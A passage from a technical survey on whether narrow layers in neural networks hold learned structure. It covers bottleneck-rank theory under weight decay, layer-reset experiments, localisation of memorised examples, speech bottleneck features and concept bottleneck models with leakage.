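f(x) = h(g(x))

where g turns the input into k numbers and h turns those k numbers into the output. Both g and h must be continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces, like the functions that ReLU networks compute. This rules out tricks such as packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits.

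Suppose a building has 100 thermometers and 100 fans, and each fan's speed depends only on the average temperature. The function from readings to speeds has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, but its bottleneck rank is 1, because g can compute the average and h can compute every speed from it.

### What it costs to carry a dimension

A deep network for the fans could compute the average in its first layers and the speeds in its last ones. The layers in between would only have to pass on the average. Suppose these layers have to pass on k nonnegative coordinates, which ReLU doesn't change. The weight matrix that does this with the smallest sum of squared weights has k singular values of 1, and the rest are 0. That sum, which weight decay penalizes, equals the sum of the squared singular values, so it is k for each layer and kL for L layers. With 50 layers of 100 units, the total is 5,000 if they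 pass on all 100 readings and 50 if they pass on only the average.

Shrinking a coordinate and enlarging it again later doesn't reduce the weight decay penalty. A singular value of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, but the next layer then needs a singular value of 2, which adds 4. The total is 4.25, compared with 2 for leaving the coordinate unchanged in both layers.

For a network without activation functions, which computes a single matrix A with singular values s_i, there is an exact formula:

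R(A; L) = L Σ s_i^(2/L)

In a 50-layer network, a direction strengthened a hundredfold adds 1.2 units per layer to the weight decay penalty, an unchanged direction adds 1, and a dropped direction adds none. The penalty in a deep network therefore depends mostly on how many directions the network keeps.

The layers that compute g and h also add to the weight-decay penalty, and squeezing the data into fewer coordinates may make these functions more complicated. Suppose one solution keeps five coordinates and has a penalty of 40 units for g and h, while another keeps two and has a penalty of 100. With 10 layers in between, each adding one unit per coordinate, the totals are 90 and 120, so the five-coordinate solution has the lower penalty. With 50 layers, the totals are 290 and 200, so greater depth favours a smaller k.

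### Jacot's theorems

Jacot proved that, as the number of layers grows, the cost per layer lies between two kinds of rank:

Jacobian rank of f ≤ lim R(f; L)/L ≤ bottleneck rank of f

The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. It can differ from the bottleneck rank. For example, a function that returns every point of a circle unchanged has a Jacobian rank of 1, because points can only move along the circle, but a bottleneck rank of 2, because no continuous function can map a circle to a line without merging points. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) extended the lower limit to a wider class of functions, but the conjecture remained open.

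A preference for few dimensions can lead a network to learn a function whose rank is too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by mapping each input to its own point on a line and then bending the line through the required outputs. In a deep enough network, a solution of roughly this kind has the smallest weights, even if the true function has a higher rank. But the line has to get longer as the training set grows. If the outputs fill a two-dimensional region, 100 times as many examples make the line about ten times as long, so the function has to change very steeply.

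Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, added a correction that accounts for this steepness:

R(f; L) ≈ L R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f)

R⁽⁰⁾ is the minimum squared parameter norm per layer in the limit of infinite depth, and it equals the bottleneck rank if the conjecture holds. R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular the function is and is at least 2 log|Jf(x)|₊, where |Jf(x)|₊ is the product of the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian at x. Only the R⁽⁰⁾ term grows with the depth L, so depth determines the balance between low dimensionality and regularity.

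The 2023 paper also proves that the weights themselves form a bottleneck. Suppose that ‖θ‖² is at most kL + c and that the Jacobian has rank k at some input x. Then each weight matrix W_ℓ has a counterpart P_ℓ, with k singular values of 1 and the rest 0, such that

Σ ‖W_ℓ − P_ℓ‖² ≤ c − 2 log|Jf(x)|₊

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of layers, so in a very deep network almost every layer must be close to its counterpart. If the right-hand side is 10 and the network has 1,000 layers, at least 900 of them are within a squared distance of 0.1. The guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. With 100 layers, the same reasoning only shows that at least 90 are within a squared distance of 1, which is large enough to allow a whole extra coordinate.

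Low-rank weights don't always give low-dimensional representations, because the values in the layers might grow without limit as the network gets deeper. Jacot found a function for which the smallest weights make this happen. To exclude it, he assumes that the squared weights are spread evenly over the layers and that the output's total sensitivity to the weights grows no faster than the depth L. Training with a large learning rate favours such solutions, since it can't settle where the output is too sensitive. Under these assumptions, almost all layers have approximately k-dimensional representations.

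### Where the coordinates come from

Small experiments show the same structure at moderate depth. Jacot trained a network with 13 layers of 100 units each on 500 examples of a function with a true rank of 4. The function had 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The middle layers had approximately four dimensions, and ReLU had almost no effect there. The theory assumes very wide layers, and the width known to be sufficient for 500 examples is 250,500 units, but 100 were enough in this experiment.

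In the 2023 experiments, on a task of rank 2, deeper networks ended up with lower ranks. Over each range of depths where the rank stayed the same, ‖θ‖² rose linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as expected if each coordinate adds one unit to ‖θ‖² per layer. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights shrank to zero. Jacot often saw networks keep too many dimensions, but never saw one fit the data with too few.

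Another of his networks had 25 layers of 200 units. Its input was a long list of numbers giving the starting point of a small optimisation problem, and it had to predict how the error in that problem would change over the following steps. The answer depends almost entirely on two quantities, the starting point's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. The weight matrices in the middle layers had two large singular values. By the second hidden layer, starting points that differed only by a rotation around the axis already had nearly the same representation, so the network had learned this symmetry before the long run of low-dimensional layers began.

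This supports the narrow-layer claim better than the tunnel in image classifiers does, because the few coordinates in the middle contain everything the output depends on. A researcher who decoded them would learn which quantities the network uses, but not how it computes them from the input or turns them into an answer. Those steps are done by g and h, which lie outside the stretch, while the layers inside it mostly copy the coordinates.

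The claim also does not clearly identify one layer, because all the hidden layers have the same width and many of those in the middle have nearly the same dimension. The two directions of a two-dimensional representation can be spread over all 200 units, so they need not correspond to two neurons.

The number of dimensions can nevertheless affect a classifier's decisions. If the classifier has a bottleneck rank of 1, its classes lie along a line, where each boundary point separates only two of them. Three classes therefore cannot meet at a single point in the input space. When Jacot trained networks to separate four classes in a plane, such meeting points appeared with two layers but not with nine. Explicit weight decay made little difference, probably because the usual loss for classifiers has a similar effect on the weights.

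### Frequencies in convolutional networks

*Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (Wen and Jacot, 2024) extended the theory to convolutional networks, where the surviving dimensions are waves. Any channel of an image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The constant component is the channel's average, low frequencies describe broad shapes, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

The convolutional networks analyzed blur each channel slightly at every layer, which weakens high frequencies more than low ones. If blurring multiplies a frequency by m, the weights have to multiply it by 1/m to preserve it, which adds 1/m² units to the weight-decay penalty. A frequency that blurring halves adds four units per layer, compared with one unit for a frequency that blurring leaves unchanged. The convolutional version of the bottleneck rank is the sum of these penalties over all the frequencies and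 channels that the network keeps.

Wen and Jacot proved that this sum is an upper limit on the cost per layer in very deep networks, and conjectured that the two are equal. They also proved that nearly all the weight matrices keep the same few frequencies if the total squared weight is close enough to a lower limit set by the Jacobian. Their proof for the representations covers only networks without blurring and again needs an assumption about the learning rate.

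They trained networks on four tasks:

| Task | What survived in the middle |
|---|---|
| Classify MNIST digits | Six constant components |
| Reproduce images of handwritten zeros | Three constant components, four waves of the lowest frequency, one of the next |
| Reproduce random shapes filled with a fine pattern | The shape in low frequencies, the pattern in a single high one |
| Predict the next four frames of a falling ball | Two pairs of low-frequency waves, plus a constant that carried no information |

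In the ball network, the positions of the stronger pair of waves encoded where the ball was, and their offset from the weaker pair encoded its velocity. A physicist would use the same two quantities to predict the ball's path. In the network for zeros, Wen and Jacot changed the strength of one surviving component at a time and found that some components controlled recognisable properties of the digit, such as its size, boldness or angle.

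In the shape-and-pattern task, the original images contain only high frequencies. The low-frequency description of the shape appears only after nonlinear processing in the first layers, so those layers again found it.

The digit classifier stayed low-dimensional until the output, as expected with only ten classes. Part of its structure came from the design, because a final averaging step removes everything except the constant components. Its six dimensions are fewer than the nine that neural collapse would produce. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) examines this difference in a simplified model and finds that the rank falls as layers are added. The model's low-rank solutions can reach a lower training loss than neural collapse while separating the classes less well.

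Wen and Jacot used filters that were as large as the image and wrapped around its edges, so waves are the natural way to describe what passes through the bottleneck. They expect ordinary small filters to produce a bottleneck too, but perhaps one that is sparse in some other way.

### When copying is free

The argument so far depends on weight decay penalizing layers that copy their input, but a residual block can copy its input without any penalty if its correction r(x) is zero.

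Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, studied leaky ResNets, whose skip connections let through only part of the signal:

next layer = (1 − a)x + W ReLU(x)

The weights W have to replace the fraction a that leaks away, and this adds more to the weight decay penalty when x has more dimensions. Jacot and Kaiser call this part of the penalty the "cost of identity". Another part grows when the representation changes quickly from layer to layer. With a strong leak over many layers, the total penalty is lowest when the representation quickly becomes low-dimensional, changes slowly while it stays low-dimensional, and then moves quickly to the output.

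One test used a function that maps 20 numbers to 5 and then back to 20, and the networks recovered the five dimensions. A second function went from 30 numbers to 6, then 3, then 30. About 30% of the way through, the network stayed at an intermediate dimension that may correspond to the six numbers, and it narrowed to three dimensions at about 70%. A researcher who examined only the narrowest stretch would miss the earlier stage of the computation.

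The layers with more dimensions also seem to need more computing steps. Spacing the layers more closely near the input and output gave small but consistent improvements on test data. Jacot and Kaiser always saw the fast changes at the two ends, though they couldn't prove that none occur in the middle. The number of surviving dimensions varied by one or two between solutions.

Ordinary ResNets, without a leak, may still favour few dimensions because of their first and last layers. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, showed that it can be cheapest to keep the weights of these two layers small and let the residual blocks amplify the signal. Each dimension then needs its own amplification. For an infinitely deep network with linear blocks of two layers each, a direction of strength s costs

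μ(1 + ln(s/μ))

if s is greater than μ, which is the weight of the penalty on the residual blocks relative to the first and last layers. With μ = 0.01, a direction of strength 10 costs only 1.4 times as much as one of strength 1, so the number of directions matters more than their strength. If μ is large, the cost is simply proportional to strength and the preference for low rank is weaker. Boix-Adsera proved that for small μ the suitably scaled cost in nonlinear ResNets again lies between the Jacobian and bottleneck ranks. The paper reports no experiments.

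### Local rank and information

In *Learning to Compress*, Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024) tried to connect falling rank with the information bottleneck. They define a layer's local rank as the average rank of its Jacobian with respect to the input, counting only singular values above a threshold ε. Local rank measures the number of directions in which the layer responds noticeably to small changes in a typical input.

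For networks with the smallest weights that solve a task, they proved that at least one layer has a limited local rank. In very deep classifiers, the limit approaches

2‖W_ℓ‖² / ε²

where ‖W_ℓ‖ is the largest singular value of that layer's weights. If this value is 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 200. Their experiments used hidden layers of 200 neurons, for which such a limit would exclude nothing.

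In a three-layer network trained on normally distributed random data and a four-layer network trained on MNIST, local rank fell in every layer late in training, so no one layer stood out as a bottleneck. Patel and Shwartz Ziv identify this fall with the compression phase, but a layer with few dimensions can still carry many bits, since even a single noiseless neuron can keep every input distinct.

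The connection between rank and the information bottleneck (IB) is firmer when the representation is noisy. For normally distributed inputs and labels, the best representation under the IB objective is a noisy linear map whose rank rises in steps as β increases. Patel and Shwartz Ziv trained noisy networks on an approximation of that objective and saw a similar rise. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, local rank also rose with β, but accuracy fell. This is odd because a larger β gives more weight to information about the label in the objective as they write it.

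### What training reaches

These theorems about bottlenecks concern weights that are as small as possible or nearly so, and none proves that gradient descent finds such weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, took a step towards a proof by analysing the start of training from very small weights. The weights grow fastest in a direction that is nearly rank 1 in the deeper layers, although it may have a higher rank in the first few. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows like ℓ^(1/4), so the factor only doubles when the layer is 16 times as deep. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the bottleneck rank then increases step by step until the network can fit the data.

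Measurements of trained networks partly agree with the theory. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, the middle layers had a lower effective rank, and too much decay made the weights collapse. In *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026), the effective rank of the learned representation dropped sharply to ten, the number of classes, once weight decay was strong enough.

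Low-rank weights could also help explain accuracy on new data. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, derived bounds in which the number of examples needed grows roughly as W × r × L², where W is the network's width, L is its depth and r is the rank of its weight matrices, so halving the rank would roughly halve the number of examples the bounds require.

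Weight decay doesn't always produce low-rank weights. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes networks that had learned algorithms. Keeping only the 50 strongest directions of each weight matrix's change during training preserved about 88% of the squared change, but the networks performed no better than chance. Performance began to recover only with 80 to 100 directions, so directions that account for little of the change can evidently still affect performance. Stronger weight decay made the matrices harder to reduce.

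Large language models show a related kind of compression. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that a small change at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B can affect the final layer in only about seven of 4,096 directions, measured by effective rank. The figure was about 326 in an untrained OLMo model, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the low value. The paper doesn't attribute it to weight decay. The measurement concerns the Jacobian, and the seven directions may differ from one text to another. Llama therefore needn't contain a seven-dimensional layer, because the representations as a whole can need more dimensions, as with the circle.

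## Resetting one layer at a time

Probes, information estimates, recoverability and rank describe what a layer contains, but not whether the network depends on what the layer learned in training. Spiridonov and colleagues did compare trained layers with random ones, but they measured only each layer's output, not the effect on the network's answers.

A reset test measures that effect. A researcher puts untrained weights into one layer of a trained network, leaves the other layers unchanged, and measures accuracy again without further training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran two versions of the test in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. Re-initialisation restores the weights the layer had just before training, which requires a saved copy. Re-randomisation draws new weights from the same distribution. Neither set of weights contains anything learned from the data, but training fitted the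 other layers to a layer that started from the initial weights, not the newly drawn ones.

### Dense networks

Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on MNIST with three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random ones reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. They call a layer critical if resetting it badly damages the network. When they reset layers to their initial weights instead, only the first layer was critical. Resetting either of the other hidden layers or the output layer did little damage.

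*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated both tests on 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units. Before any reset, the networks averaged 96.8% accuracy on MNIST.

| Layer | Units in and out | Nominal compression ratio | Points of accuracy lost with initial weights | Points lost with new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 784 to 512 | 1.5 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
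| Second | 512 to 512 | 1 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| Third | 512 to 512 | 1 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| Fourth | 512 to 512 | 1 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| Fifth | 512 to 512 | 1 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| Output | 512 to 10 | 51 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

A layer's position fits the effects of resetting it to its initial weights better than its narrowing does. The output layer compresses over 30 times as strongly as the first layer, but resetting it reduces performance less than a fifth as much. The second layer doesn't narrow at all, yet resetting it reduces performance nearly as much as resetting the output layer. The two layers that narrow are still the two whose resets reduce performance most, which seems to favour the narrow-layer claim, and this design can't separate the first layer's position from its mild narrowing.

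When Zhang and colleagues compared whole networks, resetting any layer after the first did less damage in networks with wider hidden layers. The effect was clear on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10. Narrow networks apparently need training in most of their layers, while many layers of a wide network can stay close to random. This links narrowness to learning, but all the hidden layers in each network had the same width, so it gives no reason to expect more learning in one of them than in another.

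### Damage from a mismatch

The last column of the table does not measure how much each layer had learned. Suppose a layer has one unit for cats and one for dogs, and the output layer answers "cat" whenever the first unit is more active. If new weights happen to make the first unit respond to dogs and the second to cats, a probe will do as well as before, but the network will get every answer wrong.

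Resetting the fourth layer to its initial weights, for example, removes everything training put there but lowers performance by only 1.4 points. Resetting it to new random weights removes the same learning and lowers performance by 87.4 points, so almost all of that damage must come from the poor fit between the new weights and the other layers.

Mason-Williams and colleagues traced part of the poor fit to the signs of the weights. They gave the new random weights the signs of the initial weights but kept the new sizes. The networks performed better than with entirely new weights, and the layer's units more often matched the original units in when they were active. Training had apparently kept many of the initial signs, and the later layers relied on them.

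Some of the 39.9 points of accuracy lost by resetting the first layer may also come from mismatch. The later layers adapted to the outputs of the trained first layer, and its initial weights produce different outputs. After the reset, the networks still classified about 57% of the digits correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Researchers can also try to correct the mismatch that a reset creates between layers. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, then reset parts of it and measured how quickly it memorised a new set of labels. When they kept the input directions and singular values of the convolutions' weights and reset the rest, the network retained some of its head start on the new labels, but an alignment step that restored consistency between the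 layers was important for preserving it. When they reset the input directions and singular values instead, alignment didn't help. So a reset without alignment can hide useful structure that is still in the weights.

Yu and Guth also kept only the output layer, the narrowest in the network. This preserved a large head start, but the layer's weights had grown almost 24-fold during training. When they scaled the weights back to their initial size, the head start disappeared. The convolutions kept their head start after the same rescaling. At least in this memorisation task, the narrowest layer's head start came from the size of its weights, not from any structure in them.

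### VGGs and ResNets

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, more layers were critical than in the dense network, but the order was similar, with early layers sensitive and late ones able to be reset to their initial weights. The sensitive layers in VGG16 therefore have fewer channels but more values in total than the late ones. The nominal ratio per patch can't explain the order, because it is the same for the second convolution and the last.

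Training must cause at least part of such an order. *Layers Matter* (2026) reports a sensitivity score for each layer of several convolutional networks. Early layers tend to score highest after training, but before training the order is reversed. In an untrained ResNet-50, the score rises from about 301 at the first layer to about 127,000 at the output. The layer widths are the same before and after training, so they can't determine the order by themselves.

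ResNets have critical layers at several depths. They consist of stages, and each new stage normally begins with a block that halves the height and width of the feature maps and doubles the number of channels, which halves the total number of values. Zhang and colleagues found that each stage behaves like a small VGG, with its sensitive part at the start. The sensitive blocks therefore tend to be those that change the resolution and channel count and reduce the total number of values.

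This is the closest match between compression and dependence in the experiments, but the skip connections offer another explanation. Resetting an ordinary block leaves its skip connection intact. In the first block of a stage, the input and output have different shapes, so the skip connection needs its own weights. These weights are lost in the reset, so no path stays intact. The harder task, ImageNet, also made many ordinary blocks sensitive, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

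Because Zhang and colleagues reset whole blocks, their results can't show whether ResNet-50 depends on the narrow convolution inside a block or on the wider layers around it. Mason-Williams and colleagues reset single layers in a ResNet-34 that was 73.3% accurate on ImageNet. They had no saved initial weights, so they could only draw new ones:

| Layer with new random weights | Average accuracy afterwards |
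|---|---|
| First convolution of the network | 0.4% |
| First convolution in a block | 2.5% |
| Second convolution in a block | 36.4% |
| Convolution on a skip connection, where the shape changes | 15.8% |
| Output layer | 0.1% |

In most of these blocks, the two convolutions have the same number of channels and the same nominal ratio of 9, but resetting the first does far more damage. The shape changes in only three of the 16 blocks, so these changes can't explain the low average for first convolutions.

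Zhang and colleagues had found that many residual blocks tolerate even new random weights. The difference may come from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages recorded with the trained weights. New weights can make those averages wrong. Zhang and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments but still found clear differences between layers when they put it back.

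### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, reset the convolutions of a ResNet-18 to their saved initial weights, one at a time. On CIFAR-10, resetting most of them had little effect, but the second convolution in the first block of the second stage was a clear exception. In the standard design, this layer comes right after the convolution that halves the resolution and doubles the channels, and itself keeps the number of channels at 128.

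They then replaced the division into critical and other layers with a continuous measure. For module i, here a single convolutional or fully connected layer, they move the weights along a straight line between their initial values θ⁰ and their final values θᶠ:

θ^α = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

At α = 0 the module is back at its initial weights, and at α = 1 it is fully trained. They also add random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights. The module criticality is the smallest value of

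α² ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit, with α and σ both between 0 and 1. A module that can return all the way has a criticality of 0. Suppose another module has moved a squared distance of 100 and can go only halfway back, to α = 0.5. If it tolerates noise of 0.1 there, its criticality is 0.25 × 100 / 0.01 = 2,500. If it tolerates only half as much noise, the figure is 10,000.

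Neither how far the weights had moved nor their singular values distinguished critical modules, the ones the network depends on, from the others.

Chatterji and colleagues derived a generalisation bound from the sum of the criticalities. For all nine networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the measured sums are too large for the bound to exclude any error rate. The sums still ranked 28 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly by their generalisation gap, better than the other measures they tried. But two of the nine were dense networks with much larger gaps than the rest, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. Among the seven convolutional networks, the sum ranked 14 of 21 pairs correctly. The sum also describes the whole network, so it isn't evidence that narrow modules are more critical than wide ones.

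### When layers cover for each other

A layer can contribute to the network's answers even if resetting it does little damage. Suppose two residual blocks each add 2 to the score for "cat", and the network answers "cat" if the total exceeds 1. Resetting either block alone changes no answers because the other still adds 2, but resetting both changes every answer.

Zhang and colleagues found such effects when they reset several layers together. A dense network with five hidden layers of 256 units tolerated having any one layer after the first reset to its initial weights, but not all of them at once. They could reset about half of the network if they chose every other layer. The same was true of ResNet-152. This may be why resetting the whole tunnel of a VGG19 did so much damage, even though late VGG layers can be reset one at a time.

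They also trained ResNets in which every block except the first of each stage kept its initial weights, and others with these frozen blocks removed. The table gives error rates on test images.

| Network and images | Full network | One such block reset, on average | All such blocks left untrained | All such blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
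| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained without the extra blocks did almost as well, so they were nearly unnecessary. On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet-152 added only 0.7 points to the error, but training without any of the extra blocks added almost 10, so together they contributed much more than the single resets suggested.

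### Whether memorised examples sit in one layer

Retraining a layer after a reset can repair a mismatch between layers, but it can also replace the learning that the reset removed. When *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation* (2025) kept the first block of a trained ResNet-20, reset all the later layers and retrained them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.0% to 91.2%. This doesn't show that the original later layers were unimportant, because the retrained layers could learn from the same images.

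Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, avoided this problem by leaving the memorised examples out of the retraining. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, which a network can only memorise. After training, they reset one layer of a small ResNet to its initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the memorised wrong labels to nearly all the mislabelled images, although the retrained layer had not seen those images since its reset. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce those labels.

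If the wrong labels don't come back, that doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution. On MNIST, one layer recovered over 70% of the wrong labels partway through retraining but finished below 10%.

Earlier researchers had placed memorisation in the last few layers, partly because nearest-neighbour probes can predict the incorrect training labels only there. Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to an earlier checkpoint and found that the last layers mattered little for producing these labels. The layers that mattered most varied with the network and the images, and were largely the same for mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. A probe can therefore first detect a label in a layer even when the network barely needs that layer's training to produce the label.

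The memorised labels were easier to locate in individual channels. Maini and colleagues switched off channels one by one in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each time choosing the most influential, until the prediction for an image changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for the others, and the channels were scattered over many layers. They also reserved some channels in each layer for particular training images in a separate experiment. Switching those channels off after training reduced accuracy on the memorised labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%.

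## Networks built with a narrow layer, and whether that layer can be read

In the networks used in the reset tests, the narrowest layer is usually the output, and in ResNets the skip connections carry information past the narrow layers inside the blocks. Other networks have one narrow layer that their designers included deliberately, with no path around it. The narrow-layer claim should hold for these networks if it holds anywhere.

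### Bottleneck features for speech recognition

Speech recognisers of the 2000s took as input a short list of numbers, called features, for every hundredth of a second of sound. In some systems, these features were the output probabilities of a neural network trained to identify phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

Grézl, Karafiát and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic and Bottle-Neck Features for LVCSR of Meetings*, thought that a network's hidden layer might give a speech recogniser better features than the output layer. The recogniser had to distinguish phonemes in the context of their neighbours, but the network's outputs ignored that context. An ordinary hidden layer was too wide because the recogniser couldn't handle several hundred features, so they built a network with a narrow one.

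Grézl and colleagues trained a network whose input was 368 numbers describing about a third of a second of sound, and whose output covered 135 classes, three for each of 45 phonemes. The middle of its three hidden layers was the bottleneck, with between 25 and 45 units. They put it in the middle because the network needs layers before the bottleneck to extract good features and layers after it to classify them. After training, they discarded everything after the bottleneck, about 30% of the weights, and used the bottleneck's values as features.

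For comparison, they trained a network of the same size without a bottleneck and reduced its 135 output probabilities to the same number of features. The table gives the share of words the recogniser got wrong in about two hours of recorded meetings.

| Number of features | Bottleneck features alone | Output probabilities alone | Bottleneck plus 39 standard features | Probabilities plus 39 standard features |
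|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.3% | 28.9% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| 30 | 26.9% | 28.1% | 25.2% | 25.9% |
| 35 | 26.6% | 27.9% | 24.9% | 25.6% |
| 40 | 26.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| 45 | 26.2% | 27.3% | 25.0% | 25.7% |

The bottleneck features gave a lower error rate at every size, and they also did better than the 39 standard features alone, which gave an error rate of 28.7%. Grézl and colleagues had no separate development data, so they tuned two settings of the recogniser on the test recordings. This probably made all the error rates somewhat too low, but both kinds of features had the same advantage.

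The narrow layer in the middle of a network was more useful than the output of a network without one, even though the network without one classified phonemes better. That network classified 51.0% of the moments in held-out speech correctly, compared with 47.5% to 48.2% for the networks with a bottleneck.

Grézl and colleagues didn't test the wide hidden layers on either side of the narrow one, so their result isn't evidence that the narrow layer held more than its neighbours. Within the range they tried, networks with wider bottlenecks were more accurate on phonemes, and the recogniser got fewer words wrong when it had no other features. They made the layer narrow to fit what the recogniser could accept. Only the recogniser had to read the layer, and nobody asked what the layer's units meant.

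### Predicting a hidden state

Nobody knows exactly what a speech bottleneck ought to contain. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, chose a task where the answer is known. They simulated systems such as the Lorenz attractor, in which three numbers change over time according to fixed equations. They then hid the three numbers x_t in a list of ten:

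X_t = R x_t + ε

where R is a random rotation into ten dimensions and ε is a little noise. The network receives the ten numbers at each time step and has to predict the next ten. They first enter a "reservoir", 500 neurons with fixed random connections to each other. A trained linear layer, the bottleneck, then compresses the state of the reservoir, and a linear readout turns the bottleneck's values into the prediction. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on three systems and tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three others that it had never received.

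The prediction error fell as the bottleneck widened to ten units, the same width as the input, and rose slightly beyond that, even though three numbers describe the hidden state completely. The bottleneck also matched the true hidden state most closely at ten units. Rajpal and Goodman measured this match on the top three principal components of the bottleneck's activity at every width, so wider layers didn't score better just because they had more units to compare.

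Much of this is explained by the readout, which is linear and has to work for every rotation. From three units, it can only produce predictions in a fixed three-dimensional subspace of the ten-dimensional space. On average, 30% of a randomly rotated signal's variance lies in that subspace, and the readout cannot predict the rest, however well the three units track the hidden state. Ten units remove this limit. The best width in this network therefore depended on what the output had to produce rather than on how much the layer had to track about the hidden state.

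The activity of the ten units was nevertheless about three-dimensional. As in the networks where weight decay produces low-dimensional layers, counting units would not have revealed the learned structure.

Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the network needs a bottleneck to generalise, because without one it fitted the training data but failed on new rotations and new systems. However, the reservoir's connections never change, so removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer that learned a representation. The failure may have come from losing this layer rather than from losing the compression. Bottlenecks of more than ten units did only slightly worse than the best one, which fits this explanation.

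They also measured how much single reservoir neurons revealed about the future of the three main components. Among networks whose components predicted their own future equally well, those whose single neurons revealed less made better predictions. A representation can therefore work well and still be hard to follow neuron by neuron.

### A narrow layer with named units

Concept bottleneck models are supposed to be readable by design. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an image network to have one unit per human concept, such as "black wings", and trained each unit to predict whether its concept applied. The rest of the network has to work out the answer from these units alone. If g is the part that predicts the concepts c from the image x, and f is the part that predicts the label y from the concepts, joint training minimises

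L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the error on the label, L_C is the error on each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. The two parts can also be trained one at a time.

One of their tasks was to sort photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 concepts. As controls, they trained a network with the same 112-unit layer but no concept labels, and another without the narrow layer.

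| Network | Species errors | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|
| Concept layer, f trained on the true concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Concept layer, f trained afterwards on g's predictions | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Concept layer, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Narrow layer, no concept labels | 17.5% | 9.3%, with linear probes |
| No narrow layer | 17.3% | not measured |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for the narrow-layer claim. Passing everything through 112 units barely reduced accuracy, so the layer kept the information needed to produce the output. But narrowing the layer didn't organise the network around the concepts that birdwatchers use. Linear probes recovered those concepts from the network's layers with almost three times as many errors as a layer trained to predict them. The concept layer was readable because it was trained with extra labels.

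Those labels also made the network rely less on the background of an image. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place during training and shuffling the pairings for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept networks.

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct the units. In the other task, grading knee arthritis from x-rays using ten concepts, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But when Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in joint training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The later layers had learned to use the units differently from what their names suggested.

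### Leakage

A unit named after a concept can also pass on other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". A classifier that received only the two concept scores should have been right half the time but was right 69% of the time.

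The concept part was trained before the classifier, without any information about odd and even, so the extra information in the units did not come from that task. It comes from the scores being graded. Scores of 0.02 and 0.0001 for "is a four" both mean "no", but the image with the higher score looks more like a four. The scores therefore reveal roughly where each image lies among all the others, and the classifier can use that.

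*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

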